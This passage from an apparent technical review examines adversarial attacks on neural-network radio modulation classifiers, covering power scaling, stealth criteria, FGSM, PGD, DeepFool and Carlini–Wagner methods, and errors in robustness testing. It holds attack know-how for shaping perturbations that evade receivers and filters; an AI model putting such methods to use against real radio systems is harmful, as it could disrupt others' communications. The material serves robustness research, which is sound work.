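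*Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio* (O'Shea and West, 2016) describes a third scaling, used in RML2016.10a. O'Shea and West scaled each stored window of 128 samples to unit energy, so the average power is only 1/128 per I/Q pair.

| Scaling | Average power per I/Q pair | ε at PSR −10 dB | ε at PSR −20 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average power of 1 | 1 | 0.224 | 0.071 |
| Unit energy per symbol, 8 samples per symbol | 0.125 | 0.079 | 0.025 |
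| Unit energy per 128-pair window | 0.0078 | 0.020 | 0.0063 |

Readers therefore can't judge an attack's strength from $\varepsilon$ unless they also know how the signal was scaled. Zhang, Fu and colleagues used a limit of 0.1 on RML2016.10a. For FGSM, that puts the perturbation 17 dB below a window with an average power of 1, but 4 dB above a window with unit energy. Scales also differ between fields. Flowers and colleagues compared their 0.079 with the 0.007 that fooled an image classifier in a well-known example with a photograph of a panda, though they warn that the tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

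Normalisation inside the classifier can also change the scale. Flowers and colleagues normalise each input to an average power of 1 during preprocessing, after which the same perturbation shifts each value by more than 0.2. Normalising leaves the PSR unchanged because it multiplies signal and perturbation by the same factor, but an attack computed after normalisation needs an $\varepsilon$ in the new units. It is safest to measure the power of the windows at the point where the perturbation is added.

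Flowers and colleagues express the noise as $E_s/N_0$, the energy per symbol divided by the noise power per unit of bandwidth. Under the usual definition, this is larger than the SNR of the individual samples by a factor of $\text{sps}$, the number of samples per symbol. With eight samples per symbol, the difference is 9 dB, and using $E_s/N_0$ as the SNR in the conversion formula then gives a PNR that is 9 dB too high.

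### Windows that already contain noise

O'Shea and West added the noise while simulating the radio channel and scaled the windows afterwards. The power of a stored window is therefore $P_s + P_n$, and a tester who takes it for the signal's power underestimates the PSR. With the SNR as a plain ratio rather than in decibels, the true value is

$$\text{PSR} = \frac{P_r}{P_\text{window}}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\text{SNR}}\right)$$

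The error is 0.4 dB at an SNR of 10 dB and 3 dB at 0 dB, which may be tolerable. At −10 dB it is 10.4 dB, because the signal supplies only one eleventh of the window's power. A perturbation with a tenth of the window's power is then slightly stronger than the signal. At −20 dB, the error is 20 dB.

If the SNR label is right, a tester can correct for the noise by multiplying the window's power by SNR/(1 + SNR), which gives the signal's power. In RML2016.10a the label is doubtful because the dataset has a noise-scaling fault that doubled the SNR range. If a label of 10 dB stands for a real SNR of 20 dB, a perturbation meant to match the noise has ten times the noise's power. A tester can avoid both problems by generating the signal and the noise separately and measuring each before adding them.

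### Staying below the noise

Sadeghi and Larsson call a perturbation "(quasi) imperceptible" if its perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) is at most 1 (0 dB), meaning that it has no more power than the noise already present at the receiver.

A limit that allows the perturbation as much power as the noise becomes looser as the SNR falls. At 18 dB, the perturbation may have 1.6% of the signal's power. At 0 dB it may be as strong as the signal, and at −10 dB ten times as strong. A perturbation that strong could mask the original transmission with a complete signal of another modulation. The classifier would then be right to name the other modulation, and the test would show nothing about its weaknesses.

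A perturbation with as much power as the noise can also be easy to detect, because it doubles the background power. The average power of 128 independent samples of Gaussian noise varies by about 9% from one window to the next, so a receiver calibrated to its normal noise level could detect the doubling in a single window. A PNR of −10 dB adds 10%, which is close to the normal variation, but averaging over 100 windows would reduce that variation to less than 1%.

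A strong signal makes this kind of detection much harder. At an SNR of 10 dB, a perturbation as strong as the noise raises the total power by 9%, and the receiver can't easily tell this from a slightly stronger signal. At −10 dB, the total rises by 91%. The criterion therefore allows the most power relative to the signal at low SNR, where a receiver could notice it most easily. It is reasonable at high SNR, but at low SNR a tester should add a limit on the PSR.

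### Leaving the modulation and the message intact

*On the benefits of robust models in modulation recognition* (2021) instead defines an imperceptible perturbation without reference to the noise, as one too small to change the signal's true label. This excludes perturbations that actually turn one modulation into another.

Maroto and colleagues limit the perturbation relative to the signal's energy, which they consider a better measure of perceptibility than a fixed $\varepsilon$. They chose an SPR of 20 dB because it reduced accuracy considerably while, in their view, keeping the perturbation imperceptible. Their results then led them to conclude that 20 dB was too strong for QAM16 and QAM64, where it could change the underlying modulation so that even the best defence could do no better than chance.

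Constellation geometry supports that conclusion. Turning QAM16 into QAM64 takes about 4% of the signal's power. A perturbation with 1% has half the necessary amplitude, so if all of it fell within the signal's band, it could move each point about halfway, to where the received value is equally close to both constellations. Moving BPSK's points halfway to QPSK would take much more, about 15% of the signal's power, or a PSR of about −8 dB. A single PSR limit for all modulations is therefore too loose for dense constellations or too strict for sparse ones, and Maroto and colleagues suggest setting a separate limit for each class.

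If the message matters, the natural test is whether the intended receiver can still decode it. Flowers and colleagues argue that bit error rate should play the role that human perception plays in vision research. This test suits a self-protection attack but not a direct-access attack, whose perturbation never reaches the intended receiver. It is also a weak measure of secrecy, since a receiver may decode every bit correctly and still detect something odd in the waveform.

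### Traces in the sample values

An FGSM perturbation is especially easy to see in BPSK. If the receiver has corrected the phase, a BPSK signal lies entirely in the I values and the Q values contain only noise. FGSM adds $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ to every I and Q value, so half of the perturbation's power goes into Q, where there is no signal to mask it. This produces the two-level, box-shaped wave that Flowers and colleagues saw in their noise-free example.

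Noise blurs these two levels. At a PNR of 0 dB, $\varepsilon$ equals the standard deviation of the noise in each channel, which is also the point at which two equal bell curves centred on $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ merge into a single hump. A histogram of the Q values therefore has two peaks above 0 dB and one at or below it. This partly justifies the noise criterion for FGSM on BPSK, although the merged hump is still wider than the noise alone would make it. A phase or frequency error that rotates the constellation also helps to hide the perturbation, because it puts part of the signal into the Q values.

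Attackers can shape a perturbation to resemble noise. Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems* that an optimised perturbation is easy to tell apart from the noise a receiver expects. They train one network to generate perturbations and a second to distinguish them from Gaussian noise, penalising the generator when the second network succeeds. This pushes the perturbation's values towards a Gaussian distribution, but the values can still repeat or follow a pattern over time, which noise would not.

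*Radio Signal Classification by Adversarially Robust Quantum Machine Learning* (2023) uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest difference between the cumulative distributions of two sets of values. An adversarial window counts as imperceptible if the test finds no significant difference between it and the original data of at least one modulation. By this measure, FGSM and PGD perturbations computed on a quantum classifier were generally harder to detect than those computed on a convolutional network. But the test ignores the order of the values, so shuffling a window would not change its result. It is also lenient on short windows. For two sets of 256 independent values, it accepts a difference of up to about 0.12 at the usual 5% significance level.

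Smirnov (2024), in *Detecting adversarial attacks on random samples*, derives thresholds beyond which a perturbation of independent Gaussian values becomes impossible to detect. The thresholds depend on the perturbation's sparsity as well as its magnitude, so even in this simple case power alone does not determine whether it can be detected. They don't carry over directly to a window containing a modulated signal, because its values are not independent and Gaussian.

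Some proposed measures of stealth turn out to be power under another name. The fitting difference, which Zhang, Fu and colleagues use to judge signal quality, is

$$\text{FD} = \frac{\sum_j (x_j - x'_j)^2}{\sum_j (x_j - \bar{x})^2}$$

where $x$ is the original signal, $x'$ the perturbed one and $\bar{x}$ the original's average value. Communication signals usually average close to zero, in which case this is the perturbation's power divided by the window's power. *Intelligent Disruption* (2026), which deals with attacks on transmitters and receivers that are themselves neural networks, ranks attacks by the Euclidean distance between the clean and the attacked signal at the receiver. That distance is the norm of whatever the attack added. An actual receiver could not compute either measure, because it has no clean copy to compare with.

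### Spectral shape

The jumps between $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ contain high frequencies, so an FGSM perturbation spreads well beyond the signal's band. At eight samples per symbol, an RML2016.10a signal fills a small part of the digitised band. Zhang, Fu and colleagues assign the signal 31 of the 128 frequency bins, which leaves only noise to hide the perturbation in the other 97.

They measure this leakage with the out-of-band energy ratio, which *Spectrum Focused Frequency Adversarial Attacks for Automatic Modulation Classification*, an earlier paper from 2022, calls the out-spectrum energy ratio:

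$$\text{OBER} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\text{perturbation energy outside the signal's band}}{\text{total perturbation energy}}$$

In direct-access attacks, FGSM, PGD and universal perturbations all put at least 22% of their energy outside the band (−6.64 dB), compared with the 76% that white noise would put there. The study's own attack, which adjusts only the frequencies inside the band, put less than 2% there (−17.62 dB). When the transmitter added the perturbation, the standard attacks put at least 44% of their energy outside the band, and a band-limited version put 8% there.

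The PNR compares total powers, so it doesn't measure how power is distributed across frequencies. Zhang, Fu and colleagues found dense peaks in the spectra of universal perturbations. A perturbation with the same total power as the noise, but concentrated in 4 of the 128 frequency bins, would exceed the noise in those bins by 15 dB. Comparing the two frequency by frequency would show this.

Out-of-band energy is also easy to remove. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Domain Constraints*, simulated an eavesdropper who filters the signal before classifying it. They used HisarMod2019.1 signals at an SNR of 18 dB and perturbations at a PSR of −20 dB, which gives a PNR of −2 dB. The filter passed 135 kHz of a 200 kHz band. They counted how often each attack changed a correct answer:

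| Attack | Success without filter | Success after filter | Change in PSR from filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 91.9% | 41.1% | −1.59 dB |
| PGD | 97.7% | 44.6% | −1.38 dB |
| Band-limited PGD | 92.8% | 90.2% | −0.27 dB |

The filter removed less than a third of the FGSM perturbation's power relative to the signal, but the attack's success rate fell by more than half. Such a small loss of power does not convincingly explain the drop on its own. The classifier may have been particularly sensitive to frequencies outside the signal's band, or the filter may have disrupted a pattern that needed all of its parts to work.

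Wen and colleagues propose the narrowband PSR, which counts only the perturbation and signal power that passes the filter. Among perturbations with the same ordinary PSR, they treat a higher narrowband PSR as better concealment because the filter removes less of the perturbation. However, this measures whether the perturbation passes the filter, and one that passes can still be easy to detect.

Moving the perturbation into the signal's band may also be a disadvantage for a transmitter that hides its own modulation, because the intended receiver's filter passes that band and more of the perturbation reaches the decoder. Zhang, Fu and colleagues nevertheless report fewer bit errors with their band-limited perturbation in the direct-access setting, and suggest that high frequencies cause most of the damage. But a normal receiver would filter out most of those frequencies before decoding. The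 perturbation's lower power is at least as likely to explain the result, since its fitting difference was close to half that of FGSM.

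## Computing the perturbation with FGSM and PGD

With the power limit fixed, the tester looks for the perturbation within it that most increases the classifier's loss. FGSM and PGD use the input gradient to choose a perturbation, because there are too many to try one by one. A window of RML2016.10a has 256 values, so even if each could only move up or down by one fixed amount, there would be $2^{256}$ perturbations. The calculations here assume a white-box attacker with direct access to the classifier's input.

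### The best single step

Let $g$ stand for the input gradient $\nabla_x L$. A small perturbation $r$ raises the loss by about

$$r^{\mathsf T}g=\sum_i r_i\,g_i$$

Which perturbation makes this sum largest depends on the kind of limit.

Suppose that no value may move by more than $\varepsilon$. The attacker can then maximise each term separately. The term $r_i g_i$ is largest when $r_i$ has the full size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as $g_i$, so

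$$r=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g),\qquad r^{\mathsf T}g=\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$$

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced FGSM for images in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Limiting the change to each value made sense there. An 8-bit image stores brightness in discrete levels, and they argued that a classifier has no good reason to react if every pixel changes by less than one level.

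Now suppose that the limit applies to the total power instead, so that $\|r\|_2\le p$. The attacker may divide the power unevenly among the values. The sum equals $\|r\|_2\,\|g\|_2\cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the perturbation and the gradient, and it is largest when the two point the same way:

$$r=p\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},\qquad r^{\mathsf T}g=p\,\|g\|_2$$

Sadeghi and Larsson use this power-limited step on I/Q samples. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) calls it the "Fast Gradient $L_2$" method.

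Both steps also work for targeted attacks. The attacker computes the gradient with the target label in place of the true one and subtracts the step, which lowers the loss for the target.

### What the sign step wastes

Suppose the input has four values, the gradient is (0.8, −0.1, 0.05, 0.3), and the perturbation's total norm may be at most 0.2. FGSM spreads this norm evenly, so each value moves by $0.2/\sqrt4=0.1$. Using the normalised gradient instead means multiplying each gradient entry by $0.2/0.862$, where 0.862 is the gradient's norm.

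| Gradient entry | Sign step | Share of power | Rise in loss | Normalised gradient step | Share of power | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.100 | 25% | 0.080 | 0.186 | 86% | 0.149 |
| −0.1 | −0.100 | 25% | 0.010 | −0.023 | 1% | 0.002 |
| 0.05 | 0.100 | 25% | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.3% | 0.001 |
| 0.3 | 0.100 | 25% | 0.030 | 0.070 | 12% | 0.021 |
| Total | | | 0.125 | | | 0.172 |

FGSM puts half of its power into the second and third values, which contribute only 12% of its effect. It would need 1.9 times the power (2.8 dB more) to match the normalised gradient.

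This penalty depends on how unevenly the gradient is spread across its 256 entries. If all the entries have the same magnitude, the two steps are identical. If the entries follow a bell curve, FGSM needs about 2 dB more power for the same rise in the linearised loss. The penalty is bigger if a few entries are much larger than the rest.

With a limit of 0.1 on each value, the ranking reverses. The normalised gradient must be scaled down until its largest entry is 0.1, and it then raises the loss by only 0.093, compared with 0.125 for FGSM.

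A power limit is usually more realistic for a radio attacker than FGSM's limit on each I and Q value, so much of FGSM's popularity in this field is inherited from computer vision. Its constant magnitude does suit a transmitter whose amplifier distorts high peaks. But an amplifier limits the magnitude of each I/Q pair, and the best step under that limit would point each pair along its own part of the gradient. FGSM can choose only among four diagonal directions, so it loses about 0.9 dB relative to that step if the gradient's directions are evenly spread.

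### Where the linear approximation breaks down

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations because they behave almost linearly. For a linear classifier, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation possible when each input value can change only by a limited amount. They demonstrated this with logistic regression on handwritten 3s and 7s, where FGSM raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

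*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts the linear explanation for deeper networks, many of which are linear only within small regions of the input space. The study found that an image and its FGSM version lay in different regions, and that the network was less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. The study did not cover radio signals, but VT-CNN2 uses the same kind of piecewise linear unit. FGSM still works, but its single gradient describes the loss less accurately as the step gets longer.

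### PGD step by step

PGD takes many short steps and computes a new gradient before each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed it as a general test of robustness. In a form that covers both kinds of limit, which *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) also uses, the update is

$$r_{t+1}=\Pi\big(r_t+\alpha\,d(g_t)\big),\qquad g_t=\nabla_x L(\theta,\,x+r_t,\,y)$$

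Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $d$ turns the gradient into a direction, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns the perturbation to the permitted size. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose a random perturbation $r_0$ within the limit. For a per-value limit, *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) describes drawing each value uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. For a power limit, the tester can take a random direction and a random length up to $p$.
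2. Compute the gradient at the perturbed window $x+r_t$.
3. Move a distance $\alpha$ along $\operatorname{sign}(g_t)$ for a per-value limit, or along $g_t/\|g_t\|_2$ for a power limit.
4. Project. For a per-value limit, set any value of $r$ above $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ and any value below $-\varepsilon$ to $-\varepsilon$. For a power limit, multiply the whole perturbation by $p/\|r\|_2$ if its norm exceeds $p$.
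5. Repeat from the second step, and keep the most damaging perturbation found along the way, which may not be the last.

PGD requires the gradient at the current perturbed window, which is easy to get wrong in code. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025) evaluate it there in *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification*. Mądry and colleagues and Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler write it at the original window $x$, presumably as shorthand. A program that used the original window every time would repeat the same step and eventually arrive at the FGSM perturbation.

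In the four-value example, the perturbation after the power-limited step is (0.186, −0.023, 0.012, 0.070). Suppose the gradient at this new point is (0.3, −0.1, 0.4, 0.2), so the third entry is now the largest. A step of size 0.05 brings the norm to 0.238, and scaling it back to 0.2 gives (0.179, −0.027, 0.040, 0.074). The total power is unchanged, but more of it now goes to the third value, whose entry in the first gradient was small.

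The basic iterative method is PGD with a per-value limit and no random start. Momentum methods add a decaying sum of earlier gradients to each new one. *Adversarial examples attack based on random warm restart mechanism* (2021) reports that this speeds up convergence and improves the direction of the update. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) warns that these variants are so similar to PGD that running all of them is unlikely to reveal much more than running one.

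### Step size, number of steps and restarts

PGD can't refine the perturbation if its step size $\alpha$ is too large. When $\alpha$ is at least $2\varepsilon$, a sign step from anywhere in the permitted range moves every value to or past the limit, and the projection leaves it at exactly $\pm\varepsilon$, so PGD can never settle on a value between these extremes.

Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler tested PGD step sizes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 with a perturbation limit of 0.15 on a classifier that distinguishes Wi-Fi, LTE and 5G signals. After ten steps, the smallest step size had reduced accuracy the most. On RML2016.10a, however, they ran some of their main PGD tests with a step size of 0.01, at least twice the perturbation limits of 0.005 or less. These tests may therefore understate how much PGD can reduce accuracy.

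Steps can also be too short, in which case the attack may run out of iterations before it makes much progress. For a perturbation value to move from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$, $\alpha$ times the number of steps must be at least $2\varepsilon$. At a PSR of −20 dB and an average signal power of 1, $\varepsilon$ is 0.071, so steps of 0.007 require at least 21 iterations. The tester should allow more because the gradient changes direction along the way.

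*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing image classifiers, recommends plotting attack success against the number of steps and checking that doubling the steps does not raise the success rate. It also argues that hardly any real attacker could compute 100 steps but not 1,000. This is less true in radio, because a transmitter that perturbs live data has only microseconds per window. A worst-case test should still ignore this time limit, and the tester can separately measure what an attacker bound by it would achieve.

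The random start lets the tester run PGD several times on one window and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues ran it 100,000 times on each of several images. The loss levelled off after a few steps, and the runs ended with similar losses even though their perturbations were far apart. They conjecture that no other attack based only on gradients will find perturbations with much higher loss.

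Similar loss values do not guarantee similar accuracy, because a small difference in loss can change the predicted label of an input near a decision boundary. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that a network trained to resist attacks had an accuracy of 57.4% under the original attack and 57.2% with 100 steps. Accuracy fell to 52.9% on a subset of 1,000 images when 100 steps were combined with 1,000 restarts. Changing the step size may strengthen the attack with less computation than adding restarts. In *WITCHcraft*, Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) found that PGD without restarts was highly sensitive to the step size, and they obtained a stronger attack with no extra computation by drawing the size at random.

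### Searching for the smallest scale

FGSM and PGD take the power as given and look for the most damage. The reverse question is how little power is enough to change the label. Sadeghi and Larsson answer it with a bisection search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible scales:

1. For each of the 11 modulations in turn, treat that modulation as the target, compute the gradient of its loss, and scale the gradient to a norm of 1.
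2. Start with a range of scales from 0 to the maximum permitted norm. Move the window against the gradient by the middle value of the range and classify it.
3. If the classifier still names the true modulation, keep the upper half of the range. If it names any other modulation, keep the lower half.
4. Stop when the range is narrower than the chosen precision, and record its upper end.
5. After searching all 11 directions, use the one with the smallest recorded scale.

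Suppose that the maximum is 1 and the label changes at 0.3. The search tests 0.5, which changes the label, then 0.25, which does not, then 0.375 and 0.3125, which both do, and it keeps narrowing the range around 0.3. A precision of 0.001 takes 10 halvings. For 11 modulations, this requires 110 classifications but only 11 gradients.

The search improves on a plain gradient step by comparing several directions and by stopping soon after the label changes instead of using the whole power allowance. The target only supplies a direction, since any wrong label counts as success. At a PNR of 0 dB, this attack reduced VT-CNN2's accuracy to zero at all three SNR levels that Sadeghi and Larsson tested. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler ran plain FGSM at the same PNR and an SNR of 10 dB, and accuracy was about 40%. Their noise model was different, so the gap isn't entirely due to the search.

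The result is the smallest scale along 11 lines, which may not be the smallest perturbation overall. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same point about line searches along the FGSM direction. Bisection also assumes that the label changes only once along each line. If it changes, changes back and changes again, the search may return a later crossing.

The values that the search records can also distort an average. The search records a value close to the maximum if no tested scale changes the label, even though the attack has failed, and a value close to zero if the classifier was wrong from the start. A tester should therefore classify each window again with its final perturbation added, and exclude windows that the classifier mislabelled before the attack.

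### DeepFool

DeepFool also looks for the smallest perturbation, but it recalculates its direction as it goes. For each wrong label it takes the gap between the classifier's score for the current label and its score for the wrong one, and divides the gap by the norm of that gap's gradient. The result estimates the distance to the boundary between the two labels. Suppose one wrong label has a gap of 0.6 and a gradient norm of 3, while another has a gap of 0.4 and a norm of 1. The first boundary is 0.2 away and the second 0.4, so DeepFool heads for the first even though its score is further behind. With $w$ for the gradient of the wrong label's score minus the current label's, the step is

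$$r=\frac{\text{gap}}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w$$

This step lands exactly on the boundary of a linear classifier but usually misses the boundary of a neural network, so DeepFool repeats the calculation from the new point until the label changes.

Ke and Wang (2022), in *Minimum Power Adversarial Attacks in Communication Signal Modulation Classification with Deep Learning*, applied a method of this kind to RML2016.10a at SNRs from 0 to 18 dB. They attacked VT-CNN2 and two networks originally designed for images, and reported the PSR that each attack needed:

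| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Minimum-power method | PGD | FGSM | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VT-CNN2 | 63% | −24.8 dB | −16 dB | −12 dB | 12 dB |
| VGG11 | 69% | −21.2 dB | −11.2 dB | −10 dB | 10 dB |
| ResNet18 | 70% | −21.2 dB | −16.3 dB | −12 dB | 12 dB |

Ke and Wang's method has a 5 to 10 dB advantage over PGD, but some of it probably comes from how they calculated each attack's power. They define success as misleading the classifier on every window. Their method gives each window its own minimum power, and the table shows the average. The mostly round figures for FGSM and noise suggest that those attacks used one power for all windows, which has to be high enough for the most resistant ones. FGSM and noise never met the definition of success, because the classifier's accuracy stopped falling at about 9%.

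The required power varied greatly between modulations. AM-DSB needed only −43.1 dB, while CPFSK needed −20.1 dB. QAM16 needed about 15 dB less than BPSK, the same gap Flowers and colleagues had found on two individual windows. Because the spread is so wide, the mean of the 11 published figures depends on the averaging method. Averaging the decibel values gives −31 dB, and averaging the powers gives −27 dB.

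DeepFool can be only slightly more effective than FGSM at equal power. In Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler's test on Wi-Fi, LTE and 5G signals, both attacks had a PSR of about −12.1 dB. DeepFool reduced accuracy to 8.1%, and FGSM reduced it to 12.8%.

The 8.1% looks odd because DeepFool stops only when the label has changed. The likely explanation is that DeepFool also changes wrong labels. The classifier mislabelled about 9% of the windows before the attack, and DeepFool may have changed most of those to the correct label. The same may have happened with VT-CNN2, which was right roughly 80% of the time without an attack and 17.3% of the time under DeepFool. The attack may have succeeded on every window that the classifier originally got right.

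*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) improves on DeepFool for images. Its attack pulls each step back towards the original input to keep the perturbation small, and restarts from random points near that input.

### Carlini–Wagner and the golden ratio search

The Carlini–Wagner attack treats the search for a small perturbation as an ordinary optimisation problem. It minimises

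$$\|r\|_2^2+c\,\max\Big(0,\ \max_{i\ne t}Z_i(x+r)-Z_t(x+r)\Big)$$

where $Z_i$ is the classifier's score for label $i$ and $t$ is the target. The second term is zero once the target has the highest score, and from then on only the perturbation's power counts. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms, and the attacker usually has to try several values. This makes the method slow.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attack on Modulation Classification* (2019), Usama, Asim and colleagues attacked a network that classified the eight digital modulations of RML2016.10a. They used a slower method than FGSM because FGSM is designed for speed, not for finding the smallest perturbation. The attack clearly reduced the network's accuracy, but they don't report the perturbation's power, so their experiment can't show how much power the slower method saved.

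*Golden Ratio Search* (Sadhukhan, Shankar and Kalyani, 2024) modifies the bisection search to test a scale 61.8% of the way up the remaining range instead of halfway. The range shrinks to 38% of its length if the label has not changed at that scale, and to 62% if it has. This is faster than halving when most tests leave the label unchanged, as happens when most target modulations cannot be reached, but slower when small scales already change the label.

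Five attacks were compared on RML2018.01a at an SNR of 10 dB. The peak ratio is the largest value in the perturbation divided by the largest value in the signal, averaged over all windows. The times are for one batch of windows.

| Attack | Accuracy, Lightweight | Accuracy, RMLResNet | Accuracy, RBLResNet | Peak ratio | Time, Lightweight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 32.2% | 45.4% | 49.9% | 0.036 | 0.04 s |
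| PGD, 10 steps | 30.4% | 17.1% | 61.7% | 0.036 | 0.29 s |
| Carlini–Wagner, 100 steps | 29.9% | 6.6% | 70.2% | 0.31 | 14.9 s |
| Bisection | 23.6% | 28.1% | 47.5% | Not given | 8.4 s |
| Golden ratio search | 23.4% | 28.0% | 46.9–47.5% | 0.030–0.037 | 7.0 s |

The golden ratio search took 12 to 21% less time than bisection on the five networks used to compare them, with almost the same accuracy figures. It took about 190 times as long as FGSM on the Lightweight network. On RMLResNet, PGD and Carlini–Wagner did much more damage than the golden ratio search, which weakens the claim that it outperforms established attacks.

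A perturbation's peak is a poor measure of its power, although Sadhukhan and colleagues interpret the peak ratio as the minimum power an attacker needs. A perturbation with one large value and 2,047 small ones has a high peak but little power, while FGSM changes all 2,048 values by the full amount. The Carlini–Wagner perturbations had peaks about nine times as high as FGSM's, which does not show whether they had more or less power.

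The published settings raise another doubt. The printed algorithm limits the norm of the whole perturbation to 0.05, so changing a single value by 0.05 would reach the limit. Yet the reported peaks are about as high as those of FGSM, which changes every value by 0.05, and on RMLResNet they are slightly higher. The program may have used a different norm than the printed one. Until someone measures the total power, the comparison supports the claim about speed better than the claim about low power.

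### Signs of a badly run test

A weak attack makes a classifier look robust, so the tester has to check the attack before judging the classifier. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) applies such checks, taken from Athalye and colleagues, to an image classifier. The checks are that multi-step attacks should do more damage than single-step ones, an attack without a power limit should always succeed, and attacks that use gradients should beat attacks that don't.

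PGD should be at least as strong as FGSM under the same per-value limit, because it can produce any perturbation that FGSM can. Sadhukhan and colleagues tested both attacks on 11 networks, and PGD was clearly weaker on 6 of them. They set PGD's step size equal to the limit, at 0.05. If PGD started from the clean window, its first step produced the FGSM perturbation, and on those 6 networks the next nine steps weakened it. Keeping the strongest perturbation from the ten steps would have prevented this, and smaller steps would probably have helped too.

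RBLResNet's accuracy was 49.9% under FGSM, 61.7% under PGD and 70.2% under Carlini–Wagner, so the attacks that relied most on repeated gradients reduced it least. This order is also suspicious because RBLResNet restricts its internal values to two levels. The true gradient of such a network is zero almost everywhere, so software has to substitute an approximation. A misleading gradient would explain the figures at least as well as the inherent robustness that Sadhukhan and colleagues attribute to these networks. Testing RBLResNet with perturbations computed on an ordinary network, or with an attack that uses no gradients, could settle the question.

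Attacking windows that the classifier already gets wrong can also make PGD look weak, since the perturbation may correct the error. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that fixing one line of code breaks a defence called Sabre. It includes the reply that repeated-step attacks would have beaten single-step ones if they had perturbed only correctly classified inputs. A tester can avoid the problem by leaving misclassified inputs unperturbed and counting them as errors.

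Accuracy should reach zero as the perturbation limit grows. A perturbation with twice the signal's power can cancel the signal and replace it with an equally strong one of another modulation, so an attack that still fails at a PSR of 3 dB is not working properly. FGSM is a partial exception because its single long step may overshoot. An 11-way classifier that gives every window the same label scores 9% on equal numbers of each modulation, which matches Ke and Wang's plateau. A plateau under PGD is more likely to mean that the attack is faulty.

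If more steps or restarts change the result, the attack had not converged. The PGD attack in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) passes this test, since accuracy dropped only marginally between 100 and 1,000 steps and did not change meaningfully with restarts. An attack that has not converged may still rank classifiers correctly, even if the accuracy figures are wrong. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), using three random starts per image raised the success rates but didn't change which type of network was more vulnerable.

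Gradients can also vanish without any defence. The cross-entropy gradient shrinks towards zero as the classifier's confidence in the true label approaches 100%. This should not matter in theory, because the sign step and the normalised gradient both ignore the gradient's size. However, some software caps the probability just below 1 before taking the logarithm, which makes the gradient exactly zero above the cap. FGSM then leaves the window unchanged, so the most confident windows appear to be the most robust.

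The tester can detect zero gradients by counting them or by measuring the power of the finished perturbation, which should be $2\varepsilon^2$ per I/Q pair for FGSM. The usual remedy is to compute the gradient from the difference between logits, which doesn't flatten out at high confidence. If the classifier makes random choices internally, the tester should average the gradient over several runs before each step. Restarts also need care, because such a classifier will sometimes mislabel even a clean window if the tester classifies that window enough times.

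Software written for image attacks can cause another error because it usually clips perturbed values to the valid pixel range. Dong and colleagues give a range of 0 to 1 even when describing the Carlini–Wagner attack on modulation classifiers. About half of I/Q values are negative, so clipping to that range would set them to zero, and the classifier's resulting mistakes would have little to do with the perturbation.

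## Measuring the loss of accuracy at different signal-to-noise ratios

To measure an attack's effect, the tester classifies the same windows with and without the perturbation and compares the two accuracies. The drop depends on both the SNR and the perturbation's power, which published studies vary in different ways. Untargeted white-box attacks with direct access give the cleanest comparison because the classifier receives the perturbation exactly as computed.

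### Attacks on VT-CNN2

Sadeghi and Larsson plotted VT-CNN2's accuracy against the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) at three SNRs. Their bisection-search attack reduced accuracy to zero at all three SNRs once the perturbation had about as much power as the noise. The network lost a significant part of its accuracy even when the perturbation was ten or more times weaker than the noise.

The bisection search stops soon after the label changes, so the plotted PNR is probably the attack's maximum allowed power, and the average perturbation would have been weaker. The noise level is also uncertain because of the scaling fault in RML2016.10a. At high SNR, the PSR is the safer figure to quote for this dataset because an error in the noise label barely changes it.

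Flowers and colleagues used plain FGSM. They trained a version of VT-CNN2 with filters seven samples long, instead of three, on RML2016.10a. For the attacks, they describe generating new signals in GNU Radio, 1,000 each of BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK and QAM16, with very little noise. At a PSR of −10 dB, accuracy was below the 9% expected from random guessing. Even at −30 dB, FGSM reduced accuracy more than Gaussian noise did.

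The Gaussian noise needed 8 dB more power than FGSM to push accuracy that low, which puts it only 2 dB below the signal, an SNR of 2 dB. This is hard to reconcile with the results of O'Shea and colleagues, whose networks were still right about half the time at −6 dB. The 9 dB difference between $E_s/N_0$ and the SNR of individual samples may explain the discrepancy, in which case FGSM's real advantage would be about 17 dB. Another possible explanation is that the four digital schemes are harder to recognise in noise than the average modulation in the dataset.

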